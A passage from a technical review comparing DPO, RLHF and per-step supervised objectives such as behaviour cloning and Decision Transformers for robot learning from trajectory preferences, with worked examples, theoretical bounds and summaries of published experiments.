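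A policy can also lower the loss without learning anything useful. Attempt B, described earlier, slipped off the handle at step 41 and had nine steps left. If training makes each of those nine actions about a third as likely as before, the margin reaches 10 and, with $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. But the policy has not changed in the states before the slip, where a better choice could have saved the attempt.

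Shifting probability to unrecorded actions matters more in a long task, because a single such action may take the robot to a state that no recording covers. If the policy takes an unrecorded action on 2% of steps, 64% of 50-step attempts will contain at least one, and at 5% this rises to 92%. Once the robot is in an unfamiliar state, its behaviour depends on how the network generalises, which neither the labels nor the log-ratios in the loss restrict. This mismatch between the states in the data and those the policy reaches is called distribution shift. It also affects policies trained by plain imitation, but their loss always raises the probability of the recorded actions, whereas a preference loss may lower it.

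The usual training metrics may not show this damage because of distribution shift. The margin and the preference accuracy, even on held-out pairs, are measured on states that the old policy visited. As the new policy moves away from these states, the metrics can keep improving while the robot's success rate drops.

### How much coverage is enough

How well can any method do with a fixed set of comparisons? Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a guarantee that depends on how well the recordings cover whole trajectories. If the target policy $\pi$ produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability $d^\pi(\tau)$, and one side of the recorded pairs follows the distribution $\mu_0$, the coverage number is

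$$C_{\mathrm{traj}}=\max_\tau\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu_0(\tau)} .$$

In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed to come within a fixed distance of the target policy's return grows in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$. The number can be much smaller if the possible reward functions are simple, because it depends on how much larger a fitted reward's errors can be on the target policy than on the data. With no restriction on the rewards, every trajectory that the target policy might produce must appear in the data reasonably often. This is hard to achieve because the ratio for whole trajectories can grow exponentially with their length.

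Zhan and colleagues also prove that covering each state and action separately is not always enough, even when the return is a sum of step rewards. For example, consider a task with two steps, each a choice between left and right, where the choices do not affect the state. The recordings contain only left-then-right and right-then-left, in equal numbers. Either every left earns a point or every right does. Both recorded trajectories earn one point in either case, so no number of comparisons between them can distinguish the two cases. But the best policy goes left twice in the first case and right twice in the second. Each action appears in half the recordings at each step, which gives a per-step ratio of 2, but the best trajectory never appears.

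Ren and Xie (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They prove that coverage of states and actions is enough to learn from trajectory preferences, which agrees with the result by Jia and colleagues in the previous section. Ren and Xie's error bound is proportional to $T^2\sqrt{C/n}$, with constants that depend on the comparison model, where $C$ is the per-step coverage number and $n$ is the number of pairs.

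The two conclusions are compatible because Ren and Xie assume that both trajectories in every pair came from a single policy that chose each action based only on the current state. Such a policy could not have produced the recordings in the example. A policy that went left half the time at each step would produce all four combinations, and comparing them would show which direction earned the points.

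Many real datasets probably violate this assumption. If one person always approaches the drawer from the left and pulls slowly, and another always approaches from the right and pulls fast, the pooled recordings have the same gap as the example. Pairs that compare an expert's trajectory with a weaker policy's also violate this assumption.

The favourable result also requires the return to be a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every stage succeeds, with each recording labelled by its overall outcome. In the worst case, any method then needs a number of trajectories that doubles with each extra stage, even with deterministic transitions and a per-step coverage ratio of at most 2. By their bound, coming within 1/8 of the best success rate can take about 260,000 trajectories for 20 stages. This worst case arises only when earlier failures are not visible in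 the state. A robot's state usually shows whether it is holding the handle, but then careless recordings will rarely reach the later stages, so coverage is poor.

Neither guarantee applies to DPO, which lacks the pessimism that both methods rely on. A pessimistic method judges each policy by the least favourable reward that still fits the data reasonably well. A policy that depends on unrecorded actions then scores badly, so the recordings only need to cover one good policy. Without pessimism, as Jia and colleagues explain for learned rewards, the recordings generally have to cover every policy that training might select. The policy that put 80% of its probability on an unrecorded action has an infinite coverage ratio. A pessimistic method would avoid this policy if a low reward for that action still fitted the data, but under the plain preference loss the policy ties for the best score.

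## What goes wrong when RLHF learns a reward from trajectory comparisons?

RLHF first converts the comparisons into a reward for every step, then trains a policy to maximize that reward. Comparisons between trajectories constrain only their total rewards, so a reward model can fit every label and still assign reward to the wrong steps. A policy trained on those rewards may then combine steps into trajectories that have high learned reward but perform badly. Policy training also has other problems, such as noisy gradients and errors in the value function, some of which have no counterpart in DPO.

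### Many step rewards give the same totals

Consider again the two people who open the drawer in different ways. One always approaches from the left and pulls slowly, and the other always approaches from the right and pulls fast. Suppose that both approaches end in the same state, with the gripper on the handle, so either pull could follow either approach. The slow attempt earns 3 points in total and the fast one earns 2. Here are two sets of step rewards that agree with both totals:

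| | Rewards A | Rewards B |
|---|---|---|
| Approach from the left | 2 | 1 |
| Approach from the right | 0 | 2 |
| Pull slowly | 1 | 2 |
| Pull fast | 2 | 0 |
| Left, then slow (recorded) | 3 | 3 |
| Right, then fast (recorded) | 2 | 2 |
| Left, then fast (never recorded) | 4 | 1 |
| Right, then slow (never recorded) | 1 | 4 |

Under either set, a rater prefers the slow attempt 73% of the time, so no number of comparisons between these two attempts can distinguish A from B. But under A the best plan is to go left and pull fast, while under B it is to go right and pull slowly. If B is true and the reward model has learned A, the robot will earn 1 point, less than either person did. Raters could reveal which set is correct by comparing a recording of either missing combination with the existing attempts.

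The reward model may still get this right. If it were a table of four numbers, all starting at zero, training would raise "left" and "slow" equally and lower "right" and "fast" equally, and the policy would copy the better recording. But a neural network computes all four rewards from shared weights, so it may split the credit unevenly for reasons unrelated to the drawer.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding a point to both approaches and subtracting one from both pulls changes every step reward but leaves the total of every combination the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function leave a given kind of data the same, and whether those changes matter for a given use of the reward. They show that even unlimited trajectory comparisons only partly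 determine the reward.

### Overestimated rewards and stitched trajectories

Offline reinforcement learning can outperform the trajectories it learns from by joining the start of one to the end of another at a state they share. This is called stitching, and it is the main reason to prefer these methods to plain imitation. The algorithm usually learns an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ by moving it towards the reward for that step plus the highest available estimate at the next state.

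Because the algorithm picks the option with the highest estimated reward at each step, random errors in the estimates do not average out. Suppose a 50-step task offers two equally good options at every step, and each option's estimated reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Choosing the higher estimate overstates the reward by 0.056 on average. Over 50 steps, the estimated total exceeds the true total by an average of 2.8 points.

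*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a task that starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$, passes through $s_3$ or $s_4$, and ends in $s_5$ or $s_6$. The best route from $s_1$ is through $s_3$ to $s_5$, and it appears in the recordings. The steps from $s_1$ to $s_4$ and from $s_4$ to $s_5$ also appear, but never one after the other. The reward model estimates the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ at 3 when it is worth 2, and that error is enough to make the route that joins these two steps look best.

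Offline algorithms usually guard against errors by penalising actions that are rare or absent in the data. This does not help here, because each step of the bad route is in the data and only the combination is new. A Decision Transformer would avoid the mistake because, when conditioned on a high return from $s_1$, it imitates the recorded trajectory from $s_1$ with the highest return, which goes through $s_3$. Its limited ability to stitch trajectories together, which is a weakness when the rewards are accurate, protects it against inaccurate rewards.

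Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, tries to get the benefits of both approaches. It trains three reward models on the comparisons, rescales the predictions of each one separately, averages them, and uses the result to label every step of a larger set of recordings. It then trains a Decision Transformer on those recordings with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DT}}-\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t Q(s_t,\hat a_t)\Big],$$

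where $\hat a_t$ is the action that the transformer proposes. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises steadily, so the policy first learns to imitate and only later moves towards actions with high estimated value. At test time, the transformer proposes an action for each of five target returns, and the robot executes the one with the highest $Q$.

The experiments covered nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, plus six in which a robotic hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. For each dataset, crowd workers made 2,000 comparisons between segments of trajectories, which were 200 steps long for locomotion and 50 for the hand. In the averages below, a higher score is better.

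| Method | Locomotion | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC (maximises $Q$, with an imitation penalty) | 51.9 | – |
| DPPO (no reward model) | 64.9 | – |
| Decision Transformer on learned rewards | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| OPRL (IQL with several reward models) | 71.7 | – |
| IQL (learns values from recorded actions only) | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| FTB (generates better trajectories by diffusion) | 77.4 | – |
| QT (Decision Transformer with a fixed weight on $Q$) | 78.3 | 41.1 |
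| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

DTR's scores come from the last checkpoint, averaged over five seeds. Its best checkpoints averaged 85.1 on locomotion, so its performance did not fall sharply late in training. Its scores also varied less between seeds on some tasks. On one Hopper dataset, their standard deviation was 0.9 points, compared with 12.8 for QT and 8.2 for the plain Decision Transformer.

These results support the combination more clearly than the explanation that optimistic stitching is the main problem. If that explanation were right, a plain Decision Transformer should beat IQL on learned rewards, but it was about six points worse on locomotion. It was three points better on the robotic hand because of the pen and door tasks. Most of the other locomotion scores come from earlier papers, which may have used different settings. Tu and colleagues also prove a performance bound, but it applies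 to an algorithm that assumes the least favourable plausible reward, which DTR does not.

Changing only how the learned rewards are processed gives stronger evidence that their errors matter. The raw reward models gave nearly the same reward to very different states, which left a policy little to learn from. Rescaling the models' averaged output magnified both the differences and the errors. Rescaling each model's output before averaging worked better. It raised the score of TD3+BC, which directly optimizes for high values, from 51.9 to 64.1, but improved IQL by only one point. With the simulator's true rewards, rescaling made DTR worse.

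A more powerful reward model can also introduce errors. Tu and colleagues trained a transformer on 200-step segments, then used it to assign rewards in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. On a 712-step Hopper episode, its rewards rose and fell every 200 steps for most of the episode and barely changed when the robot jumped or landed. The transformer failed because the episodes were longer than the labelled segments it had learned from. A small network that saw only the current state and action tracked the jumps and landings well, and it gave better and steadier training results.

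DTR was still sensitive to its settings. The best maximum weight on $Q$ ranged from 0.001 for one door dataset to 3 for one Hopper dataset. A weight that is too high exposes the policy to overestimated values, while one that is too low prevents useful stitching. Finding the right weight generally requires testing policies in the environment, which is impossible with only recordings.

### Noise and value errors in the second stage

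If the policy can collect new trajectories, RLHF usually trains it with a policy-gradient method. The most common is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its basic update is

$$\Delta\theta\propto\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ says how much better things went than expected after step $t$. Expectations come from a value function $V(s)$, a second network that predicts the remaining reward from each state.

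The simplest advantage estimate subtracts the value function's prediction from the reward that followed. Suppose a task succeeds half the time, earns 1 point for success, and depends entirely on the choice at step 25. Even a perfect value function predicts 0.5 at each of the first 24 steps, so those steps all receive +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure, although none of them affected the result. After step 25, the prediction matches the result, so the advantages are zero. A good value function therefore removes the noise only from steps after the decisive one.

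Generalised advantage estimation reduces the earlier noise by relying more on the value function:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the surprise at one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a surprise affects earlier actions. With $\lambda=0$ and a perfect value function, only step 25 would receive any credit. However, errors in the value function now cause credit to go to the wrong actions. Suppose a robot takes a weak grip at step 15 and slips off the handle at step 41. If $V$ gives weak and firm grips the same value, the surprise comes at step 41. With $\gamma=1$ and a common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, that surprise counts against the harmless action at step 40 with a weight of 0.95, and against the weak grip with a weight of only 0.26.

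In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) give direct evidence of how much damage a poor value estimate can do. They trained Decision Transformers on recordings and then trained them further in a simulator, adding a loss term that pushes actions towards higher estimated value, $Q$. They compared two ways of learning $Q$. DDPG is the basic version. TD3 keeps two estimates and uses the lower one as its target, adds noise to the next action, and updates the policy less often than $Q$. On a two-legged walker with medium-quality recordings, TD3 raised the score from 71 to 98, while DDPG lowered it from 72 to 2. Across 12 locomotion datasets, the average rose by 47 points with TD3 and fell by 19 with DDPG. These runs used the simulator's true rewards, whereas an RLHF policy would also face errors in the reward model.

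Reusing old data also adds noise. PPO and GRPO make several updates on each batch of trajectories, and after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that generated the batch. Importance ratios correct for the difference, but the correction for a whole trajectory is the product of its per-step ratios, which varies more as the trajectory gets longer. Suppose each step's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the ratios average 1. A thousand 10-step trajectories then estimate an average about as precisely as 900 fresh ones. For a thousand 200-step trajectories, the equivalent is about 135 fresh ones, and for a thousand 500-step trajectories it is about 7.

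PPO avoids the product by using each step's ratio separately and limiting its effect once it moves too far from 1. This is less noisy but only approximate, because it ignores how changes in earlier actions affect which states the policy reaches. In Luo and Zhu's experiments, however, multiplying the ratios worked better than using them separately. Their segments were only 3 to 15 steps long, and by the calculation above, 15 steps still leave about 860 useful trajectories out of a thousand.

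### Does one score for the whole response cause the instability?

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that giving each response a single score is a structural cause of instability in RLHF for language models. If the reward $R$ arrives only at the end, the advantage of token $t$ is roughly $\gamma^{T-t}R-V(s_t)$. When the value function $V$ is poor and its predictions are small, $R$ dominates, so nearly every token's advantage has the same sign. One update then moves the probabilities of almost all the response's tokens in the same direction. Updates also tend to be larger for longer responses.

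They also claim that early tokens have the noisiest advantages, but their inequality does not establish this. When $\gamma$ is 1, the final score contributes equally to every token's variance, and when $\gamma$ is below 1, it contributes slightly less to the variance of early tokens. The claim can still hold because the value function predicts the score better as the response nears its end.

Their remedy divides the score among sentences, then among the tokens in each sentence. To estimate a sentence's influence, it deletes one word at a time and records the change in the reward model's score. A bargaining formula converts these influences into shares of the reward, and a small network spreads each sentence's share over its tokens. In practice, training multiplies the advantage of the whole response by a positive, bounded weight for each token. These weights change how strongly each token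 is pushed but not the direction, so the remedy doesn't solve the problem that every token in a response is pushed the same way.

Chen and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model with PPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared one score per response with division by sentence, by token, and by both. These are their measurements late in training, over three seeds, with lower numbers counted as more stable:

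| Steps 5,000 to 6,000 | One score | Sentences | Tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the training objective between checkpoints | 0.011 ± 0.026 | 0.009 ± 0.021 | 0.010 ± 0.017 | 0.007 ± 0.014 |
| Distance from the reference policy (KL) | 0.005 ± 0.001 | 0.006 ± 0.002 | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.008 ± 0.003 |
| Variance of reward scores | 0.24 ± 0.33 | 0.40 ± 0.46 | 0.43 ± 0.41 | 0.45 ± 0.42 |

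The training objective fluctuated least with the full method. In the first 1,000 steps, its average change was about a tenth as large as with a single score. But the spreads are larger than most of the differences between methods, and the single score did best on the other two measures. The full method reached a higher reward as it moved away from the reference policy, so a larger distance is not in itself a failure.

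In the stress tests, the methods that divided the reward most finely became unstable. At higher learning rates, dividing the reward by token made the policy drift fastest from the reference policy, while using a single score or dividing by sentence generally kept it closest. In an illustrative run at the highest rate, two earlier token-level methods had a negative reward for much of training, and one began to drift erratically from the reference policy after about 450 steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that very fine division can amplify noise in the reward model. Their results therefore give little support to the idea that a single score is always less stable. However, the tests used written responses, which divide naturally into sentences, and a robot's movements have no obvious equivalent.

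### Return relabelling in Decision Transformers

Decision Transformers have a further problem because they take a target return as an input. During online training, the user sets a high target to encourage better performance, but the policy usually achieves less. The standard remedy, hindsight return relabelling, replaces the target with the achieved return before training on the trajectory.

This makes sense for supervised learning, because if the robot was asked for 100 points and earned 30, its actions are a correct example of how to earn 30. But such examples may not show how to earn more. Yan and colleagues give a one-step task in which the action is a number between −1 and 1, the best reward is at 0, and all the recorded actions lie near the two ends. A Decision Transformer learns how the action varies with the requested return, but finding the peak requires learning how the return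 varies with the action. In their experiment, the Decision Transformer never found the peak. Adding a gradient from a learned $Q$ solved the task, which is one reason to combine Decision Transformers with reinforcement learning.

Relabelling then corrupts the importance ratio. Let $g$ be the requested return and $g'$ the achieved one. The action came from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s,g)$, but after relabelling the program computes

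$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s,g')}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s,g')}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s,g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s,g)} .$$

Both ratios equal 1 before the first update, but they diverge once the policy changes. Suppose the policy is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its mean action is 1 when asked for a high return and 0 when asked for a low one. The robot was asked for a high return and took action 1, but earned little. If an update shifts both means up by 0.1, the correct ratio is 0.98. The relabelled ratio is 1.46, because action 1 is two standard deviations above the low-return mean, where a small shift in the mean changes the probability a lot. Over a 15-step segment of such actions, the correct product is 0.74 and the relabelled one is about 300. GRPO's limit on the ratio would discard this segment if it scored above average. If it scored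 below average, the limit would not apply, and the update would be about 400 times too strong.

The update also trains the wrong behaviour, because it adjusts what the policy does when the target return is low, while the next attempt will again use a high target. Any improvement has to carry over to the high target through the shared weights.

Luo and Zhu tested GRPO with and without relabelling. With relabelling, the return on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, rose for a while and then collapsed. On Adroit Door, where a robotic hand has to unlatch and open a door, the policy did not learn at all. Without relabelling, the importance ratios and returns were much more stable. Luo and Zhu also blame relabelling for the poor results that Yan and colleagues had with PPO on Decision Transformers.

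Removing relabelling was not enough to make PPO reliable. Starting from human demonstrations of the door task, PPO without relabelling raised the score from 3 to 94. But when it started from a dataset that mixed demonstrations with an imitation policy's attempts, its score stayed near zero, while GRPO reached 96. In a simple maze, the policy lost an ability it already had during PPO training, and its score dropped from 50 to 0. These experiments used three runs per method. They all used true rewards, so they demonstrate that policy optimisation can fail even without errors in the learned reward.

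### Which of these problems does DPO avoid?

DPO has no value function, so it cannot collapse by optimizing toward overestimated values, as DDPG did on Walker. It also needs no importance ratios. But because it samples nothing during training, it has no new trajectories to average out the noise in its fixed set of pairs.

With DPO, the ambiguity of step rewards remains, but in the policy itself. In the drawer example with $\beta=1$, the DPO loss only requires that the log-odds of left over right and the log-odds of slow over fast add up to 1. A policy with log-odds of 0.5 for each repeats the better recording about 39% of the time, more often than it produces any other combination. A policy with log-odds of 3 and −2 fits the labels equally well, but it usually approaches from the left and pulls fast, which earns 1 point under rewards B. DPO would raise both log-odds equally if it started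 from an even reference policy and could adjust the two choices separately. RLHF's second stage, unlike DPO, searches for the combination with the highest estimated reward, so an error in the reward model is more likely to shape the final policy.

That search also gives RLHF an advantage, because a reward model can score actions and whole recordings that no rater has compared. DTR relied on this. When Tu and colleagues trained DTR only on the compared trajectories, its average locomotion score fell from 82.9 to 73.4, and its score on one Hopper dataset fell from 92.5 to 49.0. Plain trajectory-level DPO cannot use unlabelled recordings.

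The closest evidence on a method without a reward model comes from DPPO, which trains a policy directly on preferences but uses a different scoring rule from DPO's. It averaged 102.8 to IQL's 98.2 on the three locomotion datasets that include expert recordings, but 37.0 to IQL's 57.5 on the three with only medium-quality recordings. This fits the idea that direct methods do well when the data already contain good behaviour but are less able to improve on mediocre data. It is a weak test, though, because Tu and colleagues produced the scores on the medium-quality datasets themselves and took the others from the DPPO paper.

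DPO also avoids the corrupted ratio in Decision Transformers, but it still requires a choice of which return-to-go to supply when computing log-probabilities. If a task earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, supplying the achieved return pairs the winning actions with an input of 1 and the losing actions with an input of 0. Training would then discourage the losing actions mainly when the input is 0, which users don't request at test time. If every trajectory is instead given the return that users will request, both the winning and losing actions affect behaviour at test time. But the losing trajectories are then paired with a return they never achieved, a combination that the Decision Transformer did not see in its original training.

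## Are per-step supervised objectives more stable, and do they perform better?

Training a policy to copy recorded actions one step at a time is more stable than training it on preferences, mainly because the supervised loss has a point at which it stops changing the policy. Whether it also performs better depends on the quality of the recorded behaviour. Copying good behaviour can work well even on long tasks, but a policy that copies mediocre behaviour will be mediocre too. On a pretrained Decision Transformer, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and a per-step form of DPO performed about equally well. On six robot-arm tasks with mediocre recordings, training on preferences between 64-step segments outperformed SFT on every task.

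### A target at every step

Behaviour cloning, the simplest per-step method, raises the log-probability of each recorded action. Suppose the recordings take action $a$ in state $s$ a fraction $q(a\mid s)$ of the time. If the network computes a score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the score of $a$ is

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-q(a\mid s).$$

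If the gripper closes half the time in the recordings and 30% of the time under the policy, training pushes the score for closing up with a strength of 0.2. The push shrinks as the policy approaches 50% and reverses above that. With squared error, the prediction likewise settles at the average recorded action. Once the policy can rank every pair correctly, DPO has no such point where it settles, because its loss keeps falling as the rejected actions become less likely.

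Behaviour cloning limits the effect of chance imbalances in the data because its loss is lowest when the policy matches the recorded frequencies. Suppose tilting the wrist left works as well as tilting it right, but 55 of 100 recordings happen to tilt left. Behaviour cloning learns to tilt left about 55% of the time, and the loss doesn't push the policy further. Training with a preference loss on 100 pairs with a similar imbalance may keep strengthening the tendency for as long as training continues.

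The update for one step also doesn't depend on what happened later. Trajectory-level DPO pushes down the probability of attempt B's clean grasp because of its later slip, whereas behaviour cloning treats the grasp as an example to copy. Behaviour cloning also gets 50 targets from a single 50-step demonstration, while DPO gets one label from a pair of 50-step attempts. But these targets record only what the demonstrator did, so they are only as good as the demonstrator's judgement.

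Performance can still get worse if supervised training runs too long, because a large network can memorise the recordings it trains on. Hejna and colleagues reported the peak of each learning curve partly because they expected supervised methods to overfit sooner than their offline reinforcement learning baseline. The two imitation methods in the earlier BiGym 2.0 example also ended training below their peak performance.

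### Longer tasks and compounding mistakes

The classic objection to behaviour cloning is that its mistakes compound. One wrong action takes a robot to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where the next action is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a walking robot earns a point per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards, and has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step. On average, it loses about 1.3 points out of 50 on a 50-step task and about 107 out of 500 on a 500-step task, so the loss is 85 times larger on a task ten times longer.

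Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this calculation is often too pessimistic. It holds the chance of a mistake per step fixed, but longer demonstrations also give the policy more to learn from. Their analysis uses the log loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded actions. Since the log-probability of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, minimising the per-step loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of whole recorded trajectories.

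Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the trained policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^E$ at least once during a trajectory. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;R\,\rho\;\le\;\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $R$ the largest possible return, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrations. The horizon $T$ does not appear. Distribution shift adds no extra cost here because, until the first disagreement, the policy and the expert pass through the same states. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting.

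For a task with a reward of 1 or 0 and a million candidate policies, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to guarantee with 95% probability that behaviour cloning comes within ten percentage points of the expert's success rate, whether the task has 50 steps or 500. At 50 steps, the DPO bound in an earlier section gave no information with fewer than roughly 14 million pairs. However, behaviour cloning only has to match the expert, whereas the DPO bound concerns the best policy for a reward, with no demonstrations of that policy to copy.

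The result requires the candidate policies to include the expert. It also works best when the policy uses the same weights at every step, as a Decision Transformer does, because $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with the horizon if each step had its own policy. The table shows how the error bound scales, leaving out the complexity of a single step's policy.

| Reward | Same weights at every step | Separate policy for each step |
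|---|---|---|
| One success or failure per trajectory | $1/n$ | $T/n$ |
| Up to one point at every step | $T/n$ | $T^2/n$ |

The guarantee is weaker when the expert's actions vary. The error then falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. With a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, but with a single success or failure at the end, the bound still has no explicit dependence on the horizon. Decision Transformers with continuous actions get this weaker guarantee, because treating squared error as a log-likelihood assumes that the expert's actions vary around a mean.

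Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning trained experts in a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider over several horizons. After they rescaled the rewards for length, the gap to the expert did not grow with the horizon, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. Results for text generation were similar but less clear. Foster and colleagues still expect offline imitation to be unstable in some real applications, and consider existing theory too coarse to explain when.

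### Failures that teach nothing

Behaviour cloning can't use a label that marks an attempt as bad. Copying a failed attempt teaches the policy to repeat the failure, and discarding it also discards its good steps. Training only on successes can still teach the policy bad steps, because some attempts succeed by luck.

Suppose a robot uses a firm grip in 100 recorded attempts and a loose grip in 900. The firm grip opens the drawer 90% of the time and the loose grip 10% of the time, so each produces 90 successes. A policy that copies the successes will use each grip half the time, although the firm grip is nine times as reliable. A Decision Transformer with a target return of 1 does the same, because it learns the actions the robot took in attempts that earned that return.

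The example comes, without the drawer, from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* With unlimited data, a policy trained to predict actions from the state and the return $g$ converges to

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\mu_{\mathrm{data}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)},$$

where $\mu_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the policy that made the recordings. The fraction favours actions that often led to the requested return, but it multiplies the recorded frequency, so a good action that the recordings rarely contain stays too rare. Changing the target doesn't help. The only other return in the data is 0, and a policy that aims for 0 takes the firm grip about 1% of the time.

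DPO does better on these recordings because it also uses the failures. Suppose we pair successes with failures at random. Among the possible pairs with different grips, the firm grip is the successful one in 72,900 (90 firm-grip successes times 810 failures with the other grip) and the failed one in 900. If the reference policy copies all the recordings and $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy takes the firm grip 90% of the time.

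| Training method | Firm grip | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all recordings | 10% | 18% |
| Copy successes, or Decision Transformer with target 1 | 50% | 50% |
| DPO on successes against failures | 90% | 82% |
| Best possible | 100% | 90% |

The difference comes from the 810 failures with a loose grip, which show how unreliable that grip is. But comparisons do not always correct for luck. In the earlier breaking-handle example, DPO and the Decision Transformer both favoured the yank.

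Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove when return conditioning does work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest chance, at any step, that the reward or the next state differs from its usual value. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest fraction of recordings, over all starting states, that achieve the target return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and the target drops by each reward received, the policy falls short of its target by at most

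$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)T^2 .$$

In a fully deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so asking for the highest possible return produces an optimal policy if some recordings achieve that return. The guarantee weakens quickly when the environment is random. With one surprise per thousand steps, $\alpha=0.1$ and $T=50$, it allows a shortfall of 30 points out of a possible 50.

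The number $\alpha$ depends on whole trajectories, so it can shrink exponentially as they get longer, just as the earlier coverage ratios could grow. So although a Decision Transformer avoids the noise of trajectory-level losses, its guarantee of improving on the recordings still requires coverage of whole trajectories. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem in which the number of recordings required grows exponentially with the horizon, whereas a method that learns values step by step only needs each transition to appear in the data. Their bound for a limited number of recordings also shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the dataset's size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

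### SFT and DPO on a pretrained Decision Transformer

In *The State of Reinforcement Finetuning for Transformer-Based Agents*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and DPO on the same Decision Transformer, Prompt-DT, which also receives a short piece of a demonstration that identifies the task. They pretrained it on 45 tasks, then fine-tuned it on 50 recorded trajectories for each new task, without further interaction with the environment. The tasks fell into four groups: a simulated ant that must run in a given direction, a simulated cheetah that must do the same, a cheetah that must reach a given speed, and a robot arm from the MetaWorld benchmark.

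The experiments compared four choices of which parameters to train: only the prompt, small adaptor modules inside an otherwise frozen network, a separate small policy whose output is added to the frozen model's action (called a decorator), and the full model. The averages below use expert recordings and three seeds. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 284.08.

| Method | Prompt | Adaptor | Decorator | Full model |
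|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 315.05 | 331.69 | 321.73 | 336.07 |
| DPO | 313.73 | 333.38 | 314.66 | 326.83 |
| GRPO | 315.47 | 333.24 | 313.04 | 325.23 |
| PPO | 312.55 | 327.70 | 323.03 | 329.62 |
| CQL (offline value learning) | 313.49 | 321.63 | 322.83 | 312.53 |
| SFT with a learned value | 317.07 | 335.87 | 334.16 | 372.09 |
| DPO with a learned value | 318.39 | 339.46 | 330.08 | 362.13 |

SFT's average return was nine points higher than DPO's with full-model training, while DPO's was less than two points higher with adaptors. These averages combine returns on very different scales, and the nine-point lead comes entirely from the ant group, where SFT scored 401.63 and DPO 360.96. On the other three groups together, DPO was slightly ahead. Across the 16 combinations of task group and trained parameters, DPO scored higher in eight, SFT in seven, and they tied in one. DPO's scores also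 varied no more between seeds overall than SFT's, so there is no sign here that DPO was less stable.

But DPO was applied here to single actions rather than whole trajectories. Each pair consisted of a recorded action and a randomly perturbed copy of it in the same state, with the recorded action always preferred. The pairs contained no information about success, so the experiment compares two ways of imitating an expert. It doesn't test how a Decision Transformer would respond to preferences between whole trajectories.

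It is unclear why this loss would teach a continuous-control policy anything. Suppose the policy is a Gaussian with a fixed variance of 1 and mean $\mu$, the reference policy has the same variance and mean $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the perturbation adds $d$ to the recorded action. The margin is then $d(\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}-\mu)$, which does not depend on the recorded action. If perturbations in both directions are equally common, the loss is lowest when $\mu=\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Yet DPO improved on the starting model by 30 to 49 points on average, so the implementation presumably differed from this simple case, perhaps by training the variance as well.

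The scores also can't rule out instability during training. Hu and colleagues tuned each loss by grid search, which could hide a narrow range of good settings, and reported the best checkpoint of each run, which could hide a late collapse. When training changed only the prompt, every method scored 414.22 on MetaWorld, the same as before fine-tuning, with no variation between seeds. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of parameters in the prompt. But a run that got steadily worse would have produced the same score if the starting model counted as a checkpoint.

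The paper argues that SFT and DPO generally benefit from training the full model, but that training the full model with reinforcement learning causes oscillation because the updates are noisier. The paper's average results support this for SFT, but DPO did best with adaptors and PPO with the full model. The differences are small enough that several could be due to chance.

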